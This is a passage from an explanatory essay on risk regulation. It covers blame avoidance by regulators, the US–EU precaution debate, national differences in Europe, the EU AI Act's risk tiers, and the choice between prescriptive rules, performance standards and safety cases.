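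Police, probation and social services began to make decisions together, which improved the flow of information and meant that no single agency would carry all the blame for a tragedy. They adopted written checklists for assessing offenders. To protect themselves, local police and probation officers tended to err on the side of caution and classed many people as high risk. A few councils refused to house such offenders. The government eventually created secure accommodation in a prison for the few it could not place elsewhere, and local residents opposed that too.

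Officials mostly delayed action on benzene. They began to monitor city air systematically in the early 1990s and published the results on the internet and teletext, which saved them from answering each request separately. In 1997 the government set a target of 5 parts per billion but delayed it until 2004, by which time it expected cleaner engines and fuels to make the target achievable with little burden on drivers. An Act of 1995 had already made local councils responsible for assessing air quality. Hood and Rothstein suggest that this may have been a way to shift blame, since it was no longer clear whether ministers or councils would be at fault if the air stayed dirty.

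Officials became much more open about pesticides in water after privatisation, but were slower to do so about pesticides in food. The government tested food systematically from 1988 and published the results without naming the sellers. In 1999 it decided to name the retailers and suppliers. It still reported only once a year, however, and gave suppliers at least eight weeks' notice, so a supermarket with a bad result could say it had solved the problem long ago.

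Each hypothesis fitted some of this behaviour. Many councils just did the work on air quality, as the simplest hypothesis predicts. State-owned water suppliers, which had followed ministers' advice to ignore the European limit, behaved more like closed systems. The staged retreat hypothesis fitted best overall, but only the regime for drinking water clearly moved from denial to accepting openness. Elsewhere, organisations adopted new tactics in no fixed order and without any obvious change of values.

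Hood and Rothstein therefore proposed a model named after the Catherine wheel, a firework that spins. An organisation under pressure tries a response. If the pressure eases, it stops there. If not, it comes back round to the same problem and tries something else, and it may go round several times. They found six responses in the three regimes:

| Response | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
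| Delay | Puts off disclosure or action | Some European governments took years to send the European Commission figures on pesticides in water |
| Rebuttal | Denies the problem or rejects the demand | British authorities fought in court against disclosure of sex offenders' details |
| Reorientation | Rearranges responsibilities | Central government gave councils the job of assessing air quality |
| Service abandonment | Stops doing work that could bring blame | A few councils refused to house sex offenders |
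| Protocolisation | Adopts formal written procedures | Food companies used checklists to show "due diligence" after a 1990 food safety law |
| Prebuttal | Prepares an answer before the criticism comes | Agencies explained to residents how they managed offenders, without identifying any |

The model also allows for data fabrication, which others had reported in nuclear and chemical safety but Hood and Rothstein did not find in these regimes. Because the model permits any response in any order, it is better at describing behaviour than predicting it. Hood and Rothstein called their conclusions tentative.

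Organisations' views on openness depended on their position. Food companies in competitive markets wanted to know how officials set standards, but opposed openness about enforcement because the results could embarrass them. The petrochemical industry also demanded more openness about the expert panel behind the benzene target, and officials proposed to publish minutes without naming who said what. Privatised water companies had much less reason to resist disclosure, since they were monopolies and could charge their customers for improvements.

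### Safety procedures as a defence

All three regimes used some form of written procedure. The checklists for sex offenders were officially meant to improve decisions and direct limited resources to the most dangerous people. Many of the officials Hood and Rothstein interviewed said the checklists also limited blame, because someone who had followed them could defend the decision if an offender struck again. The interviews are important evidence of this second purpose, because an agency interested only in safety might have written the same checklists.

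A procedure that protects officials from blame may protect the public less well. Suppose a team is responsible for 400 offenders and can closely supervise 50. If fear of blame leads it to class 200 as high risk instead of 50, it can closely supervise only a quarter of them, and the label no longer helps it choose which quarter. Officers could defend every cautious rating, but the most dangerous offenders might receive less attention than before. The Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation summary similarly warns that "by the book" protocols can sacrifice effectiveness to legal defensibility.

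Self-protection can also have good effects. Agencies that wanted to spread the blame for sex offenders had to share what they knew, and councils that might be blamed for benzene levels had to base their plans on published measurements. Hood and Rothstein concluded that blame avoidance can either damage or improve policy. They warned against designing regulation on the assumption that organisations will simply comply, because pressure on one part of a regime may create problems in another.

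### Risk to society and risk to the regulator

The study of blame led to a wider distinction between societal and institutional risks. Rothstein (2006), in *Colonised by Risk*, describes societal risks as those that society faces, such as threats to health, safety and the environment. Institutional risks are threats to the organisations that regulate societal risks, and include legal liability, administrative failure and loss of reputation. In a parallel development, companies were paying more attention to managing their own risks. Hood and Rothstein, in *Business Risk Management in Government*, link this partly to disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak in India and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and partly to growing legal pressure.

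The danger a risk poses to people and the blame it could bring on regulators do not necessarily rise and fall together. Radon at work was a serious danger to employees but hardly threatened the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), since few people would blame an inspector for a natural gas. Most of the danger to children from sex offenders comes from members of the children's own families, but the officials who assessed offenders were threatened by attacks in which the child did not know the registered offender.

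Rothstein, with Michael Huber and George Gaskell, argued that institutional risks come to shape how regulators see and handle societal ones, a process they called "risk colonisation". Every regulator fails sometimes, because it has limited resources and incomplete knowledge and some firms disobey. Where nobody checks its work, the failures may go unnoticed, as happened with the BSE controls in abattoirs in the early 1990s. Closer scrutiny and auditing make such failures visible. The regulator then has to record its failures and anticipate future ones, and its overseers define new kinds of failure. An attempt to improve regulation can therefore increase the risk to the regulator even if the danger to the public stays the same.

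Describing a decision in terms of risk gives the regulator some protection. If an agency has estimated a one in 10,000 chance of death, it can say after an accident that it knew this could happen and had good reasons to spend its money elsewhere. If it had promised safety, a single death would have broken that promise. Rothstein takes this point from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that describing decisions in terms of risk means anticipating failure, which makes the failure legitimate.

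Independent agencies particularly needed such protection. In traditional departments, elected ministers could justify decisions, and confused lines of responsibility often made it hard to assign blame. When governments moved the work to unelected agencies, those agencies came under closer scrutiny and had to find new ways to justify what they did. Rothstein sees this as the reason the US Environmental Protection Agency and HSE developed methods of risk assessment in the 1980s, and British regulators of finance and social housing did so later. Officials also began to treat probation, mental health care and child welfare as problems of risk, which they had not usually done before.

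Ulrich Beck attributed the spread of risk language to new kinds of danger and the sociologist Frank Furedi to scaremongering, while Michael Power, who studies auditing, thought it was partly a management fad. Rothstein claims that changes in regulation matter more than changes in the dangers that society faces, or imagines it faces. The timing supports this but doesn't settle it. Risk assessment also helps an agency with few inspectors find the worst dangers, so an agency that cared only about the public might have adopted the same methods. The best evidence comes from cases where the public's interests differ from the agency's. The cautious ratings of sex offenders are one such case. Workplace radon may be another, because an agency that set its priorities by estimated deaths would probably have looked harder for it.

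### Regulation after disasters

A disaster can change institutions after years of warnings have failed to. Rothstein cites Barry Turner and Nick Pidgeon's work on "notional normality", in which organisations work with beliefs about the world that are accurate enough for daily use. Problems that don't fit these beliefs accumulate, but the organisation carries on until a major disaster or crisis challenges the beliefs.

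BSE is a well-documented example because the judge Lord Phillips led a long public inquiry into it. Vets identified the cattle disease in 1986, and for years ministers assured the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both food safety and farmers' interests, and critics argued that it could not do both properly. Parliament created the Food Standards Agency, which began work in 2000, to take over food safety. The European Union founded its own food safety authority in 2002 and, as Lodge notes, passed new food hygiene laws after the scandals.

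All three explanations of regulation fit these reforms. Shoppers could not detect infected meat, the public was frightened, and beef producers needed to regain their customers' trust. But all of this was at least partly true before 1996, so the crisis better explains the timing.

Critics think that laws made after a crisis tend to be bad. Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, described a vicious circle. In Lodge's summary, a worried public demands action and regulators try to go the "final mile" to complete certainty. Public attention then moves to another risk, but the costly rules remain. Hood and Lodge compared politicians who respond to a scandal with a new law, hoping for relief from the press, to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell because they expected food. The Dangerous Dogs Act is an obvious British candidate for a law made this way.

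Lodge tested part of this theory on food scandals, mostly from 2006 to 2009, involving old meat in Germany, old meat and raspberries in Denmark, and spinach, tomatoes, peppers and peanuts in the United States. The study used 1,175 claims in the press about what was wrong with food regulation or how to improve it. Lodge sorted them by outlook, such as a preference for stronger authority, for consumer choice or for cooperation within groups. In all three countries, most claims favoured stronger control from above, as the Pavlovian theory predicts. The governments' responses varied more and matched the claims only to a limited extent. The Danish sample came from just two newspapers, and the study didn't measure whether the new rules worked. Still, the study suggests that politicians have more choice after a scandal than the Pavlovian theory implies.

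Some of the rules made after BSE were also fairly sophisticated. Food inspectors had traditionally looked at meat and smelled it, a method known as "sniff and poke", which cannot detect many kinds of contamination. Regulators increasingly adopted an approach in which a company identifies and controls the points in production where food could become dangerous, and inspectors check whether its system is reliable. Food companies had begun to develop this method in the 1960s, so legislators did not have to invent a remedy in a hurry. *The Government of Risk* advises reformers to look for "policy windows", moments when they can get round the usual administrative obstacles, and a crisis is often such a moment.

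It would also be unfair to compare laws made after a crisis only with ideal ones, because without a crisis regulators may do very little, as the long neglect of benzene and workplace radon shows. The evidence does not show that regulation made after a crisis is generally worse than regulation made in calmer times, though haste does seem to be a problem. Congress changed the law on aircraft certification 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, when investigators had already explained MCAS's role. British ministers, by contrast, rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act with hardly any figures on dog attacks.

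## Why do countries regulate the same risk differently?

The European Union bans the growth hormones that American farmers may give to beef cattle. But American officials have been stricter than European ones about BSE, both on imports of British beef and on blood donations that might carry the human form of the disease. A hormone acts on the body the same way in Europe and America, so the difference in the rules probably comes from politics, law or institutions. Scholars disagree about whether some countries are more cautious than others about risk in general.

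### Did Europe overtake the United States?

In *The politics of precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter and more comprehensive than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that Europe then took the lead. The date of the change is approximate, since *The new politics of risk regulation in Europe* (Vogel, 2001) put it in the mid-1980s. Vogel gives examples in a 2012 summary for The Regulatory Review. In the earlier period, the United States was stricter on car exhausts, ozone-depleting chemicals and the approval of new medicines. After 1990, the EU restricted genetically modified crops, antibiotics in animal feed and hazardous materials in electronic goods, and passed a comprehensive law on chemical safety known as REACH.

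Vogel's explanation is mainly political. From about 1990, alarms about unacceptable risks were louder and more frequent in Europe, while surveys suggested that Americans were fairly content with their existing rules. American politicians also stopped agreeing on environmental law. Republican presidents such as Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush had presided over large expansions of it, but Congress had passed no major environmental law since 1990, according to a brief by Vogel for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013). Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, the same year that Austria, Finland and Sweden, which had strong environmental policies, joined the EU. European conservatives often supported stricter rules, and EU officials linked the growth of the single market to rising standards.

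The United States and the EU also regulate differently because they require different levels of proof. American procedures increasingly required strong scientific evidence of harm before an agency could impose a rule on business, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials act on weaker evidence.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions before the science is settled. Under the mild version that governments signed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Under stronger versions, a company may not sell a product until it has shown that the product is safe. The EU put the principle into the Maastricht Treaty the same year as the Rio Declaration.

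A regulator can make two kinds of mistake about a new chemical. It can ban a harmless one (a false positive) or permit a harmful one (a false negative). Vogel sees American procedures as a way to avoid false positives and the precautionary principle as a way to avoid false negatives. Suppose that the chemical has a probability *p* of being harmful, that permitting a harmful chemical costs society *H*, that banning a harmless one costs *B* in lost benefits, and that correct decisions cost nothing. A ban then has the lower expected cost if

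*pH > (1 − p)B*, or equivalently *p > B / (B + H)*

If the harm from a chemical would be nine times as large as the benefit lost by banning it, a ban makes sense once the chance of harm exceeds 10%. A regulator that has to be 95% sure of harm before acting will therefore permit many chemicals it should ban. One that bans every suspect chemical will make the opposite mistake. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody knows the chance of harm, so two regulators with the same evidence can reasonably make different decisions.

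The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener adds that the science is never complete. Wiener (2014), in *Risk Policy*, recommends that officials make a decision, evaluate the result and then improve the decision. Both precautionary bans and permissions would then be open to revision.

### A test on 100 random risks

Vogel selected cases that seemed important. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) instead drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878. To build the list, they combined every list of risks they could find, mostly from English-language research on how people perceive danger. They then merged duplicates and removed entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift.

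Two of the researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They also rated their confidence in each score, discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final figure. If Europe had regulated a chemical in 1980 and the United States had matched it in 1990, the chemical would score +1 for ten of the 35 years and 0 for the rest, an average of about 0.29. The average therefore depended on how early each side acted as well as how strict its rules were.

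Over all the risks and years, the average was 0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to the scores they were confident about, and −0.02 when they did not. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Europe did gain some ground after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the average rose by 0.06 with the weights and 0.12 without them. The same rise would occur if between three and six of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and nothing else changed. The patterns for individual risks varied widely:

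| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became stricter relative to the United States | 21 |
| United States became stricter relative to Europe | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The balance moved towards Europe on 21 of the 35 risks where it moved in one direction. If both directions had been equally likely for each risk, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

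Some of the apparent equality comes from missing information, because the researchers scored every unclear case as 0, which pulls the average towards no difference. They found no rules for 12 of the 33 risks in the first row. But the team was based in the United States and could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which may have made the United States look stricter in the 1970s and exaggerated Europe's later rise.

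Wiener, Hammitt and two other editors published a version of this comparison in a 2011 book, *The Reality of Precaution*, along with about a dozen detailed case studies. In these too, Europe had become more cautious about some risks (genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change) and the United States about others (BSE, fine particles in the air, tobacco smoke and terrorism). Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in a synthesis also titled *The Reality of Precaution*, conclude that both sides apply precaution selectively and that the belief in a more precautionary Europe rests largely on stereotypes.

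### Why the two methods disagree

Vogel and his critics mostly agree about individual cases. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) point out that Vogel's book and their own both find Europe stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. The two sides differ on BSE, where Vogel left out the American rules on blood donation because he was studying risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues reply that farms, animal feed makers and blood banks are businesses too.

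Scholars disagree mainly because they choose different cases. A rule that is equally strict on both sides of the Atlantic causes no trade dispute and attracts little research, so a scholar who picks well-known cases will find more differences than there are in regulation generally. A random sample avoids this problem but gives a minor sporting hazard the same weight as climate change. Vogel objects that the comparison should cover only important risks.

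Wiener and colleagues could test only part of this objection. Business had helped to cause at least 80 of their 100 risks, but just five of the 80 showed a complete reversal from American to European leadership. They had no scores for how important each risk was, but they note that tobacco and fine particles, arguably the largest dangers to health in either book, both moved towards greater American strictness.

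Smaller shifts than a complete reversal would also support Vogel's argument, such as Europe pulling ahead on risks that both sides once regulated equally, or catching up on those where it had lagged. Counting these cases raises the number of risks on which Europe's relative strictness increased from five to the 21 in the table, though 14 still went the other way. The shift was also larger for risks to the natural environment, where the weighted score rose by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for health and 0.05 for safety. Vogel is probably right that Europe became stricter on a group of prominent environmental and consumer risks, but the evidence does not support the claim that it became more cautious in general.

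Some of Vogel's causes also fit the dates better than others. American presidents began to require cost-benefit analysis of major rules at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted a similar practice from 2001. If such analysis restrains regulators, it should have restrained Americans before 1990 and Europeans later, which is the reverse of what Vogel describes. Party conflict fits the dates better. According to a history of environmental law cited by Hammitt and colleagues, such laws had support from both parties in Congress until 1990, and the parties grew more divided after that.

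Neither side measured how well officials enforced the rules across all these risks. Hammitt and colleagues scored each rule from the date it was enacted, so the European limit on pesticides in drinking water would count as strict even in the years when British ministers told suppliers to ignore it.

### How Britain, France and Germany explain harm they did not prevent

Regulation also differs widely within Europe. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2012), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, compared the spread of risk-based regulation in Britain, France and Germany. Risk-based regulators accept that they cannot prevent every harm, and they concentrate on the risks with the greatest likelihood and severity. British officials have applied this approach in areas ranging from workplace safety to terrorism, but it has spread much less in France and Germany. The paper links this difference to how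 each state recognises harm it has failed to prevent, and whether it can admit that it accepted that harm in advance.

British officials can admit it fairly easily, and their wish to avoid blame gives them a reason to. French officials find this harder, because citizens expect the state to provide security and the constitution guarantees them equality. Rothstein's *Exploring national cultures of risk governance* (2013) gives the example of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Vaccinating about a third of the population would have been enough for herd immunity, the point at which too few people can catch a disease for it to keep spreading. The French health minister decided to vaccinate everyone. According to Rothstein, she had no legal grounds for choosing which third should have priority.

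The decision looks wasteful only if one assumes that the state may treat citizens differently for the good of all. Fear of blame could also explain it. If the minister had left two-thirds of the population unvaccinated, she would have been blamed for every death among them, and a minister in any country might have made the same choice. But the equality principle also limits French policy in areas where it is less convenient for ministers. Because the state formally refuses to distinguish between its citizens, it cannot easily direct anti-terrorism work at the groups it considers most vulnerable to extremism.

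French officials still have to make trade-offs, but they have traditionally discussed them in private. They put more effort into reacting quickly, with early warning systems, contingency plans and crisis units in the ministries to catch the first signs of failure.

In Germany the main obstacle is legal. Nineteenth-century liberals held that the Prussian state could interfere in people's lives only on a few grounds, one of which was to protect them from danger. This became a constitutional duty to protect, known as *Schutzpflicht*, that now underlies laws on matters from nuclear safety to rented housing. The state must act when there is a danger and has no grounds to act otherwise. Courts tolerate very small "residual" risks but have no method for weighing larger ones against costs and benefits. When campaigners challenged the safety of nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, German courts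 gave inconsistent judgments about what risk was acceptable.

Rothstein suggests that this difficulty helps to explain the precautionary principle (*Vorsorgeprinzip*), which became central to German environmental policy in the 1970s. Governments may have adopted it at least as much to deal with legal uncertainty, since nobody could say how much harm amounted to a danger that justified state action, as to act despite scientific uncertainty, which is the usual explanation. If Rothstein is right, the principle that other countries admire as a German attitude to science began partly as a solution to a problem in German law.

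### Flood protection

Flood policy illustrates the German and British approaches. Germany promises protection against any flood likely to occur at least once in 100 years, either by building defences or by prohibiting construction on the flood plain. The promise covers everyone, so a sparsely populated valley has the same claim to protection as a city. English officials used to speak of "flood defence" and now speak of "flood risk management". They define the limits of what the government will do and consider how much damage a flood would cause as well as how likely it is.

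Suppose a village of 50 homes and a town of 5,000 each face a 1% chance of flooding every year, and a flood would do £40,000 of damage to each home. The expected damage is £20,000 a year in the village and £2 million in the town. If a flood wall costs £100,000 a year in either place, an English official, who compares costs with benefits, will build one for the town but not for the village. Under the German rule both places get a wall, even though the village's costs five times the expected damage there. The English official saves money but has to explain to the villagers why the state will not protect them.

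Krieger (2013), in *The limits and variety of risk‐based governance*, compared flood management in the two countries because floods looked like an easy case for risk-based regulation. Flood disasters were becoming more frequent, budgets were under pressure, and Europe-wide flood assessments were publicly available. But Krieger found that administrative procedures and political expectations affected how officials defined and used risk. An EU flood law that requires every member state to consider risk may therefore lead to quite different decisions in each.

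### Workplace safety in four countries

These examples explain why national approaches differ, but they don't show which country protects people better. King's College London's *How states account for failure in Europe* describes a larger project, HowSAFE, that planned a closer comparison of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK in six areas, including food safety, health care and floods. One result of the project was a study of workplace safety, *Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe* (Rothstein and colleagues, 2019).

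British law openly lets employers weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it, whereas the other three countries set ambitious safety goals. This difference seems to fit the "varieties of capitalism" theory. In liberal market economies such as the UK, companies deal with each other and with workers mainly through competition and contracts. In coordinated market economies such as Germany, they rely more on negotiation with unions and business associations. The theory implies that coordinated economies protect workers better.

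*Varieties of Risk Regulation in European Work Safety*, by Paul and Rothstein, is a qualitative comparison of four countries based on many expert interviews and detailed policy reviews. The theory helped explain how each country organised its regulation, particularly when the researchers also considered its welfare system. But they found no systematic difference in how strictly the four countries protected workers. Officials in all four traded off safety against cost, and a country's stated goal was a poor guide to how strict it was in practice.

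Countries made the trade-offs in different institutions. In an earlier conference version, *Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe*, Rothstein (2015) observes that Germans and French may find the British practice of putting a value on life culturally unacceptable, yet their social insurance systems put a price on life too. These systems pay for injuries and intervene heavily in how employers deal with them. Rothstein suggests that strong social insurance may favour getting injured workers back to their jobs, while British regulators may concentrate more on preventing injuries. *The boundary conditions for regulation* (Rothstein, Paul and Demeritt, 2020) returns to the connection between welfare systems, state traditions and safety at work.

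The legal effect of a safety goal also depends on a country's legal tradition. In common law countries such as England, judges develop much of the law by deciding individual cases, while civil law countries such as France and Germany rely more on comprehensive codes. Rothstein argues that regulators and courts in the two traditions interpret an ambitious safety goal differently, so it has quite different legal effects. A country that sets modest goals in law may therefore demand as much from employers as one that sets absolute goals.

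This finding deserves some caution. The researchers compared how strict the regulation was, and equally strict countries can still have different numbers of deaths and injuries. Judging strictness from interviews and documents also leaves room for error, and finding no systematic difference is weaker evidence than measuring strictness and showing that the countries are equal. The British team did most of its interviews for the whole project in the UK. Rothstein (2017), in *How states account for failure in Europe, interview data*, lists 39 there, eight in the Netherlands, five in Germany and four in France, although partner universities in the other three countries also worked on the project. The result still agrees with the transatlantic comparison by Hammitt and colleagues, which also found that countries with very different reputations were about equally strict on average.

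### Risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU also frames its regulation of artificial intelligence in terms of risk. Its AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels. It bans uses with "unacceptable" risk, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, requires transparency for those with "limited" risk and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Separate obligations apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

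The political scientist Regine Paul doubts that this design can be fully explained by a wish to match rules to dangers. For *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024), she examined documents from the European Commission, which proposed the Act, and interviewed experts. Her interviewees included members of the expert group that advised the Commission, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*. Paul argues that risk analysis gave officials a way to divide up a new and confusing field. In her account, once they had banned a few uses on moral grounds and promised tight control of others, they could present European AI as a trustworthy brand and build a common market able to compete with the United States and China.

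The two aims are compatible, since customers may buy more AI if they have reason to trust it. The Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to remove barriers to trade between its members. This supports Paul's reading but does not prove it, because the EU uses the same power for much of its product safety law. How legislators assigned uses to levels is more telling. If safety had been the only aim, we would expect them to have relied on evidence of harm.

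The EU AI Act relies on risk assessment only to a limited extent. It defines risk in the usual way, by likelihood and severity, but its list of high-risk uses depends largely on the field in which a company uses a system, such as education or employment. Neither the Act nor the documents that accompanied it explain how legislators applied their criteria to choose these fields. A company that considers its system an exception must prove it. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes a "systemic" risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although a model trained with fewer can be just as dangerous.

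The AI Act also has no general test that weighs risks against benefits. EU law on medical devices has one, so a diagnostic program that nobody can fully explain may be acceptable if it is accurate enough to outweigh that drawback. It is unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off. The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights raises another problem, similar to the one in German courts. Whether a system violates someone's rights is a yes-or-no judgement, with no obvious place on a scale from minimal to high risk.

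These are good reasons to doubt that the Act is truly risk-based, but weaker reasons to reject its design. With a fixed list, companies know in advance which rules apply to them. Assessing each system would require data on harm that hardly exist for a new technology. A developer can also count the arithmetic operations used to train a model long before anyone can measure the model's dangers. The Commission can amend the list and the threshold as evidence accumulates. It has to consider benefits when it adds a use to the list, so its amendments could bring the Act closer to its own definition of risk.

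### Copying a regulator from another country

Countries successfully borrow regulatory ideas from each other. The EU adopted cost-benefit analysis after the United States had used it for two decades. Vogel reports that California and other American states have modelled rules on European ones, and that many global companies follow European standards even for products they sell in the United States. These cases involved a method of analysis or a product standard, and a chemical limit probably needs little change to work in another country.

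Copying a whole regulator is harder, because its work depends on courts, insurers and public expectations that do not come with it. A government that adopted Germany's ambitious workplace safety goals without its social insurance system would lack one of the institutions that make the trade-offs bearable in Germany. A French regulator that adopted British risk-based methods might find its decisions hard to defend, because they would openly leave some citizens with less protection. Officials would first need to find out what each part of the foreign regime does and whether anything at home could do the same.

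A country's reputation is a poor guide to which regulator to copy. *The Reality of Precaution* suggests that Europe is the better place to look for strict rules on chemicals, and the United States for strict rules on fine particles in the air. The purpose of a rule also affects whether it is worth copying. If Paul is right, the EU designed its levels of AI risk partly to create one market out of 27 national ones, and a country that already has a single market would need a different reason to adopt them.

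## How do regulators decide what to require and where to look?

A regulator has to choose what to demand of firms. It can tell them which precautions to take (a prescriptive rule) or what result to achieve (a performance standard). It can make them plan and document their own precautions (management-based regulation), or forbid them to sell a product until it has judged the evidence (premarket approval). It usually has far fewer inspectors than there are firms, so it must also choose which firms to check.

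Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare prescriptive rules, performance standards and management-based regulation by what a regulator can find out at reasonable cost. One question is whether it can measure the harm a firm causes, or something closely tied to that harm. The other is whether firms resemble each other and use stable technology, in which case one instruction will suit most of them. The answers suggest which requirement is likely to work:

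| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and technology is stable** | Prescriptive rules or performance standards | Prescriptive rules |
| **Firms differ or technology changes** | Performance standards | Management-based regulation |

The comparison assumes that firms generally know better than officials how to reduce the harm they cause, but have too little reason to use that knowledge or share it. Each kind of requirement is a different way for a regulator to cope with knowing less than the firms it regulates.

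### Prescriptive rules in British factories

For more than a century, British workplace safety law consisted mainly of detailed instructions. Parliament passed separate statutes for one industry after another, each with its own list of hazards and precautions. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of the results. A powered woodworking saw needed several guards even if it was a museum exhibit in a fenced-off area. But an inspector could not make a factory fully enclose a mechanically fed saw, which would have made it much safer at little cost, because full enclosure was not in the rules. Millions of people worked in industries that no statute covered.

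In 1972 a review led by Lord Robens concluded that the sheer mass of law was not making workplaces safer. The 1974 Act that followed replaced many of the law's instructions with a general duty on employers to protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under this test, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

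Prescription works well when the regulator understands the cause of a danger and knows a remedy that suits almost everyone. For example, a low-voltage electric current prevents corrosion of buried steel pipelines in a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require pipeline companies to apply one, according to *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An inspector can easily check for the equipment. Small firms may also prefer to be told what to do. When the US pipeline regulator extended planning requirements to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers to design their own safety programmes.

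The regulator also has to keep its knowledge up to date. If it requires a particular device, manufacturers have little reason to invent a better one, and firms may have to keep buying the old device after something safer or cheaper appears.

### Performance standards for power stations

The United States first regulated sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, with a largely prescriptive rule and later moved towards performance standards. From 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to use scrubbers to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust gases. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) reports that the rule encouraged companies to make scrubbers cheaper but not to make them remove more sulphur dioxide.

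In 1990 Congress set a target of cutting emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The power stations that polluted most had to hold enough permits to cover their emissions, and could trade them. Companies could now choose how to comply, and many switched to low-sulphur coal or saved permits for later years. Scrubbers also became more effective.

All of this depended on measurement. After lobbying by environmental groups, all the utilities had to install costly equipment that monitored their emissions continuously. Carrigan and Harrington report very high compliance, which they attribute to this equipment and to stiff penalties. The regulator could do its job without knowing the best way to clean up each power station, as long as it knew how much gas each one emitted.

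Performance standards are much less useful if the regulator can measure only part of what it cares about. Some child-resistant medicine packaging passed its test with children but was very hard for adults to open. Firms may also design products to pass the test without serving its purpose. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it.

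Rare disasters are even harder to measure. An oil platform may go 30 years without an explosion and then have one that kills everybody on board. The regulator could count minor injuries instead, but the National Academies warn that preventing ordinary workplace accidents may have little effect on the causes of explosions and fires. A platform with few injuries may still have a dangerous gas system. Regulators who set standards only for what is easy to count may improve the figures without making a disaster less likely.

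### The safety case after Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. In July 1988, its night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that official inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He recommended that each operator present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its platform was acceptably safe. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the energy ministry to HSE.

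In a safety case, the operator describes the platform and how it works, then identifies everything that could cause a major accident. It estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it could harm, sets out its precautions and emergency plans, and explains why any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. HSE's specialists examine the case, and the platform may not operate until they accept it. Inspectors later check whether the crew follow it. The operator must revise the case when the platform changes significantly, and review it at least every five years.

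A safety case starts with a claim and sets out the argument and evidence for it. Suppose an operator claims that a gas fire will not kill anybody in the living quarters. It might argue that detectors will shut off the gas within a minute, that the wall around the quarters can withstand the fire for an hour, and that everyone can reach a lifeboat within half an hour. Each step needs its own evidence, such as test records for the valves, a fire test of the wall and timed evacuation drills. A reviewer who learns that the drills took place only in daylight can see that the evacuation step is weak and ask for timed drills in the dark.

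A safety case is one form of management-based regulation. Other forms require food companies to design their own contamination controls and American chemical plants to analyse how an accident could start. These regimes differ in how closely officials check the plans and in whether companies must follow them. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, but the United States does not. Massachusetts requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not require them to follow the plan.

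Coglianese and Lazer explain that requiring a firm to write a plan can work even if the firm doesn't have to follow it, provided the firm's interests overlap enough with the public's. A factory that has to study its use of chemicals may discover that it is wasting expensive solvent, and will then act to save money. It might never have paid for the study voluntarily, because it could not know that the savings would justify the cost. If the precautions would cost more than the firm could save, however, the regulator has to make the firm carry out the plan as well as write it.

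To enforce this kind of regulation, a regulator must be able to tell a serious plan from a superficial one. Unlike under the other approaches, it need not know the best precautions for every site or be able to measure the harm directly. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the US government's auditors, which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate food safety plans, even though they were present in every plant. Inspectors may have no firm basis for objecting to a bad plan if the rules ask only for "appropriate" procedures, but specifying every procedure would take away firms' freedom to adapt them, which was the main reason for regulating this way.

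### Does planning reduce harm?

The best-known test of management-based regulation concerns toxic chemicals. In the early 1990s, 14 American states passed laws requiring factories to plan how to prevent pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants to compare changes in pollution at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not.

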